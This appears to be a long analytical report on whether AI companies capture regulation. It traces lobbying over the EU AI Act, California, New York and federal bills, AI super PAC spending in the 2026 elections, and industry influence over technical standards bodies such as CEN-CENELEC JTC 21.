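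The airline evidence is the strongest in this section, but it applies least to current AI proposals. Under Amodei's plan, a developer that passed the tests could enter the market even if its competitors already served every customer. The drug evidence fits his plan better and suggests that requiring approval could reduce the number of new models and favour familiar companies, even under an honest regulator. Whether the requirement is justified depends on how many of the models it prevented would have done serious harm.

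A test can also limit how many models are approved if too few people can carry it out. Suppose an agency can examine 12 models a year and developers submit 20. The backlog grows by eight a year, so after three years 24 models are waiting, or two years of work. If the agency examines established developers' models first, it may never get to a newcomer's safe model. The same could happen under the FRONTIER Act if officials licensed only one or two verification organisations and these gave priority to their largest clients.

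## Do AI firms get the laws they ask for?

Since 2021 the largest AI developers have won many changes to the text of AI laws, but they have been much less successful at preventing the laws altogether. Most of them wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and by December 2026 it had not done so. If AI companies capture the law, bills should move towards what the companies request. Anyone can check this by comparing the companies' letters with successive versions of each bill, although a match doesn't prove that a letter caused the change.

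### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI by its use and put the heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as hiring. In 2022 European governments discussed treating a general-purpose system as high-risk if customers might use it for a high-risk purpose. OpenAI objected in a paper it sent to EU officials that September, which TIME published the following June. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments.

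The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act gave general-purpose models their own duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material, instead of classifying them as high-risk. France, Germany, Italy and the AI company Mistral then pressed for codes of conduct instead, but the December 2023 compromise kept binding duties for every general-purpose model and added stricter ones for the largest. OpenAI therefore avoided the high-risk classification it had opposed, but the companies that wanted no binding rules for their models still became subject to them.

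In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to postpone the Act's main duties by two years. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began that August as planned. In November, however, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the rules for high-risk uses. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the delay had become law. It moved the two main start dates from August 2026 to December 2027 and from August 2027 to August 2028.

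The companies got a shorter delay than they had requested, and only for part of the Act. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, and several governments had also called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. The delay helps businesses that use AI in hiring or medical devices more than it helps frontier developers, whose duties as providers of general-purpose models were already in force.

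### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have had to either adopt a list of safeguards or show that the model could not gain dangerous abilities. Developers would have certified compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The attorney general could have sued a careless developer before any harm occurred.

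Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July 2024 that it would support the bill if he amended it. It wanted the state to punish developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, and opposed enforcing detailed precautions in advance. It asked him to drop the proposed agency and rule out most lawsuits before harm occurred. In August an Assembly committee removed the agency and the threat of perjury charges, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. It also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care".

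The committee left in at least one provision that might have become demanding. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that the final bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models, whose guidance might have made developers report test results from before and after they added safeguards.

Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did eight Democratic members of Congress from California and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Elon Musk supported it, along with more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI developers. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, as OpenAI, Google and Meta had wanted. He objected that it covered only the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

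Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on what to do instead. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and described the benefits of outside assessment. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow the report. His July version required developers to publish safety frameworks and, from 2030, to undergo yearly outside audits. In September, legislators removed the audit requirement and set lighter duties for developers with revenue below $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, and Newsom signed it.

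OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August, without naming SB 53, to ask that California treat developers as complying with state rules if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. SB 53 grants a small part of this request by letting a state office accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

Deleting the audits looks more like corrosive capture than any other change to SB 53, because it removed something the governor's advisers had praised. TechCrunch reported that technology companies had fought audit requirements in other bills. This evidence falls short of Carpenter's standard, because legislators might equally have deleted the audits to avoid a second veto.

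### New York, Illinois and California's audit bills

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had already dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from the bill. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, called the bill "unworkable" in an open letter that month.

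Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators promised to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with language from SB 53, removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and gained a new office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result but repeated that they wanted a federal law.

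Companies often ask states to harmonise their laws (make them match), which can reduce paperwork without reducing safety. But if the first state to act has passed a mild law, harmonisation can weaken a stricter bill elsewhere without anyone having to argue against its provisions. Hochul had her own reasons to want a law like California's, since a neighbouring Democratic governor could hardly call it extreme. Opponents of the stricter New York bill gained from the change, but the similarity between the two laws doesn't show that they caused it.

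Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the California and New York laws. In June 2026 Trahan's office listed it with those two as laws that a new federal bill would take over, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Illinois legislators could copy from the two existing laws, so a clause that suits large developers may have come from another state rather than from a lobbyist. No company letter has been tied to a change in the bill, so SB 315 isn't evidence for or against the claim that AI firms get the laws they ask for.

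OpenAI's public support for SB 813 and AB 1405, California's bills on AI certifiers and auditors, came too late to shape their text, so neither bill is a good test of whether developers can get the laws they want. SB 813's main backer was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private certification of AI.

| Law | Early version | What companies asked for | Later version | Who else wanted the change |
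|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No rules in 2021; some governments then considered a high-risk label | OpenAI: no automatic high-risk label; Mistral: no binding rules | Binding duties without the label | France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules |
| EU Omnibus | High-risk duties from August 2026 | Over 40 companies: a two-year delay, also for general-purpose models | Delay of 12 to 16 months for high-risk uses only | Draghi; several governments |
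| California SB 1047 | Safeguards before training; new agency; lawsuits before harm | Anthropic: liability after harm, no agency; OpenAI, Google, Meta: no bill | Narrowed, then vetoed | Pelosi and eight other members of Congress |
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks; audits from 2030 | OpenAI: credit for federal or EU commitments | No audits; limited credit for federal rules | Governor's advisers favoured transparency |
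| New York RAISE Act | Ban on unreasonably risky releases; fines up to $30 million | AI Alliance opposed the bill | No ban; fines up to $3 million | Governor Hochul |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not established | Not established | Duties close to California's and New York's | Two existing state laws to copy |
| California SB 813 | Certification with some protection in lawsuits | OpenAI endorsed the finished bill | Signed in 2026; certification voluntary | Fathom |
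| California AB 1405 | Enrolment of AI auditors | OpenAI endorsed the finished bill | Signed in 2026; duty to use enrolled auditors from 2029 | Not established |

### The fight over state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors supported the moratorium. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and Amodei, who wrote against it in *The New York Times*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill on 1 July 2025.

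President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some federal money left over from a broadband programme, Broadband Breakfast reported. The order could not by itself repeal a state law.

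In Utah, State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, wrote HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill then died in the senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in the primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

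The letter probably helped defeat HB 286, because the bill had met little opposition before it. The bill's defeat spared developers a new law, but the known pressure came from the White House, and nobody has shown that a company asked for the letter. The primary result suggests that sponsoring the bill did Fiefia little harm with Republican voters.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would be "minimally burdensome". Companies kept fighting individual state bills. In May the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The CCIA also estimates that federal preemption would save the US government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the CCIA assumed preemption would bring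 about.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulated how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have been fined up to $1 million a day. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter AI rules, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts before the draft came out. After its release, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override.

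The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) followed in July. It narrowed the preemption to transparency, audits and incident reporting, and let states keep rules that protect children. By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That month Trahan switched to floor preemption, which narrowed the preemption further. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

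In about 18 months, the main proposal in Congress went from blocking nearly all state AI laws for ten years to blocking only the weaker ones. The companies that wanted a single set of national rules lost ground at almost every step. They could still get one, since the revised bill has not passed and the president can veto it.

### Lobbying outlays

AI developers' spending on lobbying has risen quickly, according to federal disclosure filings. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's total rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, but much of it concerned older issues such as children's online safety. The research group OpenSecrets counted 648 companies that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. In the EU, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against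 corporate influence, put the technology industry's lobbying spending at €151 million a year in 2025.

American filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not how much it spent on each, or which side it took. In the totals, $3 million spent to support a safety bill looks the same as $3 million spent to defeat it. The filings also leave out most advertising and research grants.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

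Election spending has grown much faster. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override stricter state ones, and Public First wanted stronger regulation.

Leading the Future claims to have raised more money than its official filings show. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* said that it had raised more than $125 million in 2025. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, records $50.3 million received between August and December. The higher figure appears to include pledges. Of the $50.3 million, Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna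 gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed another $25 million in February 2026.

Public First's money is harder to trace. Its two committees that buy advertising had raised about $29 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, which use FEC data. About four-fifths came from Public First Action, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises this arrangement because super PACs must normally disclose their funders.

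Anthropic is the non-profit's largest known donor. It had given $20 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By September its gifts made up half of the $80 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the group from spending these gifts on elections. But having $40 million for advocacy lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns, so the condition does not fully separate Anthropic from the elections. Amodei also gave $1 million to the network's main super PAC, and several of his employees gave six-figure sums.

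| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, about $40 million to the non-profit arm |
| Spending for or against federal candidates, from FEC records | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Total spending reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
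| Largest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
| Supported candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The FEC spending figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and from Transformer. The larger totals and the results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Spending on state elections accounts for part of the gap, including the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida. Other technology donors spent far more. Elon Musk put over $445 million into the elections, and the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake committee spent $166 million.

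Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as its rival spent to defeat him, but he lost to Micah Lasher. Andreessen and the Brockmans got the result they wanted, so the race may deter other legislators from sponsoring AI laws. But their side also lost funding because of the race. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

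Both networks then mostly avoided close contests, because, according to people Sledge interviewed, AI had become too unpopular. He found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to competitive general-election races. One exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where Leading the Future's committees spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in a state Trump had won easily. Public First supported Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California, who had written major AI bills in their states, and both won. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

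Ads funded by AI super PACs rarely asked voters to choose an AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* also found that the AI groups' ads usually left out their donors' main concerns. Candidates who win with this help have no mandate for the donors' policy, but they know who paid for the ads and that the same donors might fund an opponent next time.

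The candidates did not always do what their backers wanted. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's donors oppose, and McAdams called for federal safeguards after the group spent $1.1 million on him. Both networks supported Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma, so at least one of them probably misjudged him or wanted to stay on good terms with a likely winner.

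### What political money buys

The best evidence that donations buy access comes from a field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet its members about a bill. All the attendees had donated to campaigns, but the researchers randomly chose which offices were told this and which were told only that the attendees were local constituents.

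Only 2.4 per cent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff when the request mentioned only constituents, compared with 12.5 per cent when it mentioned donors. Because each office was randomly assigned one of the two requests, differences between the offices probably don't explain the gap. But the percentages represent only about three offices in one group and eight in the other, so the true ratio could be much larger or smaller than five to one. The experiment also measured only who got a meeting, so it can't show whether anyone changed a vote.

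In *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (2014), John de Figueiredo and Brian Richter reviewed studies of lobbying. Interest groups were spending about $3.5 billion a year on federal lobbying, several times what they gave to campaigns, and corporations and trade associations accounted for most of the total. De Figueiredo and Richter warned that many studies cannot show what this money achieves, because companies choose whether to lobby, on which bills and when, and the reasons for those choices may also affect whether the bills pass.

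Leading the Future's candidates could have won 41 of their 48 races even if its spending had no effect. Suppose 40 of them were in safe seats and each had a 95 per cent chance of winning without help, while the other eight each had a 40 per cent chance. On average, 38 of the first group and about three of the second would win, for a total of about 41. The real chances are unknown, but Leading the Future did spread its money over many safe seats.

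A simple comparison can also make money look less effective than it is, because companies may spend most when they expect to lose. If Public First spent $15 million on the Bores race because he was behind, his defeat doesn't show that the money was useless, since he might have lost by more without it. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know how the same race would have gone without the spending.

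Some candidates supported by AI money would probably have won without it. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana after a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 to help his opponent (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). He lost by 30 points, a very large gap for advertising alone to explain. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, Kalla and Broockman estimated that campaign contact and advertising have almost no average effect on whom people vote for in general elections, but they found larger effects in some primaries. It therefore makes sense that the AI networks prefer to spend on primaries.

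Donations and votes can also match because donors choose legislators who already agree with them. Leading the Future supported Obernolte in his June primary and praised him as a proven champion on AI. He had worked on AI policy for years before the group existed. If he votes for federal preemption, the donation will seem to have influenced him, but he would probably have voted the same way without it.

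De Figueiredo and Brian Silverman (2006) estimated the return on American universities' lobbying for earmarks, which are grants that Congress reserves for a named recipient. They used differences in universities' overhead rates to separate the effect of lobbying from other influences. Lobbying had no measurable return for most universities, but it returned $11 to $36 per dollar spent for those whose senator or representative sat on the committee that controlled the money. Lobbying on AI may likewise work best when a company already has an ally with power over the decision and wants a detail that few others care about.

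Blocking a law is also usually easier than passing one. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors, followed 98 policy issues and found that the side with more money won only slightly more often than the other, while the side defending existing policy had a greater advantage. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made a similar point after the election, noting that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But his donors want a federal law that overrides state laws, so they need 60 votes too.

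### How the record fits the rival predictions

The developers won most clearly on what laws contained and lost most clearly on whether to have laws at all. In California they avoided mandatory audits and lawsuits before any harm had occurred, and in New York they avoided a ban on unreasonably risky releases. But the EU kept binding rules for their models, three states passed frontier AI laws, and the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. Most of the wins also had supporters outside the industry, such as Hochul or members of Congress, so the number of wins is an upper limit on how often the companies caused the result.

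The companies did better when one person could decide. Newsom's veto, Hochul's amendments and Trump's executive order each gave them something a legislature had refused. A governor or president who worries about jobs or access to donors may be easier to persuade than a majority of legislators. But Lamont signed Connecticut's bill despite the trade group's request.

Large developers took different sides in several major American disputes. OpenAI wanted SB 1047 vetoed after Anthropic had decided that the bill was probably worth having. Anthropic opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53, then funded a group that supports stricter rules, while OpenAI's president funded that group's main rival. Any theory that treats the industry as a single actor will get these cases wrong. Whichever law passes, one of the companies can claim to have influenced it.

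The prediction that incumbents obtain barriers to entry fits the evidence worst. As SB 53 and the RAISE Act moved through their legislatures, the bills gave small developers more protection and shifted costs towards companies with high revenue. Anthropic's draft federal bill has a lower compute threshold, which would have been evidence for the prediction, but Congress has not enacted it.

The prediction that companies weaken rules explains the amendments that removed audits and large fines from bills that passed anyway. It fits Anthropic's election spending poorly, because a company that wanted only weak rules would have had little reason to help finance the network that backed Bores and Wiener. Anthropic might still have hoped that the legislators it helped would listen to it when they wrote the details. The new Congress will provide a better test if it takes up the FRONTIER Act again, because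 Anthropic will have to say in writing which of the bill's audits and emergency powers it supports.

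## Who writes the technical standards?

Legislators often leave the hardest questions in a law to someone else. Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, for instance, the risk that remains after the provider of a high-risk system has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act does not set an acceptable level of risk. A standards committee is working out what the duty means in practice. If the European Commission approves the committee's text, regulators will presume that a company that follows it has obeyed the law. By Culpepper's reasoning, companies are likely to have more influence over the committee than over the legislature, because the public watches the committee less closely.

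### One duty, from the Act to the Official Journal

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to run a quality management system. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on this and other duties. It amended the request in 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021.

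The committee first had to decide whether to write a new standard. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC already had one for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who sits on both the European and the international committee said in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that large American technology companies pushed hard for the EU to adopt it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also the European committee's editor for the subject.

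ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to people against its own lost opportunities and profit. The AI Act, by contrast, addresses risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act. JTC 21 wrote its own standard instead, EN 18286, but the dispute had delayed the start of that work by more than a year.

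CEN and CENELEC then tried to make up time. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national bodies vote, and then a second, formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft that passed the enquiry could skip the formal vote, with any comments left for the next version. EN 18286 did not pass the enquiry. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the draft got too few national votes in January 2026 and that the countries in favour had too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments. The committee returned to the text, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July.

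An adopted standard has legal effect only after the Commission reviews it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission did this for EN 18286, which became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard is optional, but a company that ignores it has to persuade regulators that its own method is good enough, so most providers will probably follow it.

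EN 18286 was the first standard written for the Act to get this far. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on risk management (*AI Risk Management*, 2026) and logging (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) went to enquiry only in May 2026, and those on bias and data quality were further behind. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from JTC 21, many of them background reports, and 35 still in development.

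This slow progress affected the law. In late 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only once standards and other support were ready, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. Under that proposal, anyone able to slow the committee could also have delayed those duties, at least until a final deadline. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, although the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as a reason compliance had become harder than expected. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large companies of deliberately causing delays, but they offered no proof. The unfamiliar subject and more than a thousand comments would also have slowed the committee.

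### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources. It found 143 people who said they were members or whom others described as members.

| Affiliation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
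| Other | 29 | 20% |

The researchers could not confirm every person's membership. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the search probably missed over a quarter of them. The widely reported figure of 55 per cent for business includes consultants, whom the researchers grouped with companies because consultants do not have to disclose their clients.

That figure does not mean that the leading AI developers have a majority. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, in fields such as medical devices and telecoms. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society had about as many members as the American companies did.

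In its first reply, the European Commission (2025) accepted that industry had a majority and defended this as natural for highly technical work. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. It relied on a survey by the committee's own group on inclusiveness, which 146 of 195 eligible people answered. More than half of the respondents is at least 74 people, so if the 49 who did not answer all worked for industry, the share of eligible people from outside industry could be as low as 38 per cent. If none of them did, it would be at least 63 per cent. Some of the survey's "independents" may also be consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as business, so the two counts could both be accurate.

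Neither count measures influence well, because few members write the text and only national bodies vote on it. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write standards. Each national body decides its position in its own committee, where civil society is less well represented. Civil society accounted for two of the 89 members of the British committee and about 4 per cent of the French one.

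A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries support the same view in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national body has agreed, but they can help shape it beforehand.

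### What it costs to take part

Participants pay a membership fee to a national body and usually cover their own travel, but the time required is a greater burden. One member from a non-profit waited nine months just to get access to the documents. *Standards development for the EU AI Act* (White and Larsson, 2025) lists opportunity costs among the obstacles for civil society and argues that academics should take part much more than they do.

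Small firms also have less to gain individually. Suppose following the drafting of one standard takes a specialist who costs €100,000 a year. A multinational that expects a more convenient text to save it €5 million will send someone. A firm with 20 employees that would save €30,000 will not, even if a thousand such firms would together save €30 million. Stigler saw the same problem in the oil quota, except that here many of the losers are businesses.

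The EU pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. Their average annual funding ranges from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and has to cover standards for every kind of product. They can comment on drafts but cannot vote. National standards bodies may not make up for this. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) reports that 8 of 14 member states surveyed had no contact point for small firms, civil society or academics who wanted to take part.

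These groups still have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness. In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the Commission also rejected the text that large companies reportedly wanted, which counts against the idea that they control the result.

Secrecy makes it hard to judge other disputes. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended or whom they work for. The Commission refuses to release minutes and working papers, saying this would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, lists access to minutes and membership among the issues that remain open. Carpenter's standard of proof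 requires a draft, a company's comment on it and the next draft, but the public has none of these for most of JTC 21's process.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

JTC 21's standards for the Act cover high-risk uses of AI. For the companies that train frontier models, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI matters more. It is voluntary, but until harmonised standards for such models exist, providers can show compliance with the Act by following it.

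The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting between September 2024 and July 2025. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They divided the work among four groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions before drafting began.

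Model providers also met the chairs in workshops without the other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said this gave Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI privileged access, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. The chairs had good reason to ask providers which measures were feasible, but civil society groups could not correct claims made in workshops they did not attend.

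The chairs published three drafts before the final text. The second included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that providers of the most capable models had to assess. The third moved it to a list of further risks to consider. Under the final Code, providers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The change made the providers' work easier, but that does not prove they caused it. The chairs could reasonably have decided that discrimination depends mostly on how a customer uses a model, which other parts of the Act cover.

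More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta's refusal suggests that access to the chairs was not enough to control the text.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, found that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse, a subject the Act gives fairly little attention. They also warn that the discretion the Code leaves to providers could weaken those measures. A provider that writes its own risk assessment has many chances to interpret strict requirements in its own favor.

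### NIST, CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum

American standards for AI are mostly voluntary, and NIST, a government agency, writes the best known of them. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a version for generative AI in July 2024, after consulting a large public working group. Unlike JTC 21, NIST puts its drafts and finished texts online for free.

A state can then give these texts legal weight. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, protects a company from liability for some violations if it finds them through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or a similar one. NIST wrote the framework as advice, so companies that commented on it may have influenced a legal defence before Texas created it.

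The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that OpenAI wanted as the main federal regulator. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI has drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Testing gives its staff first-hand knowledge, so they rely less on what companies tell them, but they still need those companies to give them access to unreleased models.

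The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit with no public role in writing standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes guidance on setting risk thresholds, testing models and using outside assessors. Only companies that develop frontier models can be members.

No legislature has given the Forum any power, but it could acquire some indirectly. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry consensus best practices", and the Forum, as an association of those developers, is an obvious source for that consensus. If all of its members used the same weak test, each could truthfully report that it followed industry practice. The requirement would be safer if regulators also asked outside experts whether the practice was adequate.

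### From Anthropic's policy to California's law

Anthropic published its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within nine months. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own.

California's SB 53 made this practice mandatory for large developers. They must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce the risk and how they protect the model's weights from theft. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said these requirements would formalise what it and other developers already did. The EU Code calls for a similar document from providers.

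The legislature adopted the form of Anthropic's policy but not its contents. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new version and explains why. California can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which makes developers' promises more credible but gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic's advantage over its large rivals was small, because most of them had already copied the idea.

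### Evidence from product standards and employment law

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli compared international product standards with accounting standards in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), partly by surveying companies in the United States and Europe. They found that companies needed expertise and money to have influence, but also had to learn about proposals early and belong to a national system that could present one position abroad. European companies did well in product standards because each country had a single main standards body, while American companies had to work through hundreds of competing organisations. American companies had the advantage in accounting because one body set their country's standards.

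Büthe and Mattli's account helps explain why American technology companies join so many national bodies in Europe. Their European offices let them use the system that gave European companies their advantage. The account also suggests that money for travel alone would not help a small firm that first hears about a draft at the public enquiry, after the committee has settled most of the text.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when a law is vague and companies decide for themselves how to comply. After Congress banned employment discrimination in 1964, American employers adopted anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, and personnel managers promoted these as the way to obey the law. Edelman and four colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often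 without asking whether the procedures worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a partial defence against harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care, and having an anti-harassment policy could help prove that they had.

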